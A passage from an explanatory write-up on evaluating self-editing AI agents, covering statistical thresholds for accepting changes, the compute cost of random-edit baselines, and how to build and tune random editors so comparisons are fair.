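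This protection requires more evidence for each change. Splitting 5% equally among 80 tests raises PACE's threshold from $20 to $1,600, which takes 19 straight wins instead of 8. With the declining schedule, the 80th test would need about $130,000, or 30 straight wins. But the risk without such a test can also be high. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a rule that adopted changes after comparing them on only eight sampled tasks made at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs.

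### The cost of random arms

The full comparison may be too expensive. Zeng and colleagues used about 43 million tokens for each run on Terminal-Bench, so four arms of 23 runs would take about 4 billion tokens before the final tests. The no-op arm would use far fewer tokens than this estimate assumes. Writing random edits may use none, but the resulting agents still need testing.

Comparing single edits takes less compute than comparing complete loops. Zeng and colleagues recommend evaluating editors and selection rules separately. To evaluate an editor, the experimenter collects many of its edits to the same parent and measures the quality of the best ones. To compare selection rules, the experimenter has each rule choose from the same fixed pool of edits.

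Suppose two editors each write 100 working edits to the same parent, and each child is tested once. If the edits' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and the test noise has a standard deviation of 5, the experimenter has an 80% chance of detecting a 2.3-point difference between the editors' average effects. This takes 200 evaluations, fewer than five loops of 50 edits would take. The best edits matter more than the average, so the experimenter should also re-test the top few from each editor, as in two-stage evaluation. If the editor sees a randomly drawn failure before each edit, the experimenter can use the same data to check whether it fixes the failures it was shown.

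Only complete loops, not such a pool, can test whether good edits build on each other or whether an agent becomes a better editor by editing itself. But the pool can show whether those loops are worth running. If the informed edits are no better than the random ones at the first step, any advantage from the editor would have to come from later rounds.

### A random arm that is too weak

A random arm can also be too easy to beat. An experimenter who wants the informed editor to win can choose a random editor whose edits mostly break the agent, or tune it very little. Early random baselines in neural architecture search were weak in a similar way.

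It helps to compare the agent with two random editors, for example one that deletes and swaps parts and one that transplants edits the same model wrote in response to other failures. Beating only the first shows that the agent's edits are better than crude damage and rearrangement. Beating the second is much stronger evidence, because the transplanted edits differ from the agent's mainly in which failure prompted them. If the agent only ties with the second editor, its gains may come mostly from the model's general knowledge. A tie with the first would be far more damaging to the claim that the agent knows what to change.

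The experimenter should also tune the random editor, using tasks that are not part of the comparison. If they try ten versions of the informed editor's instructions, they should put similar effort into choosing the random editor's edit sizes and component list. They should then keep the random editor's settings fixed, since adjusting them after seeing the results could make either editor win.
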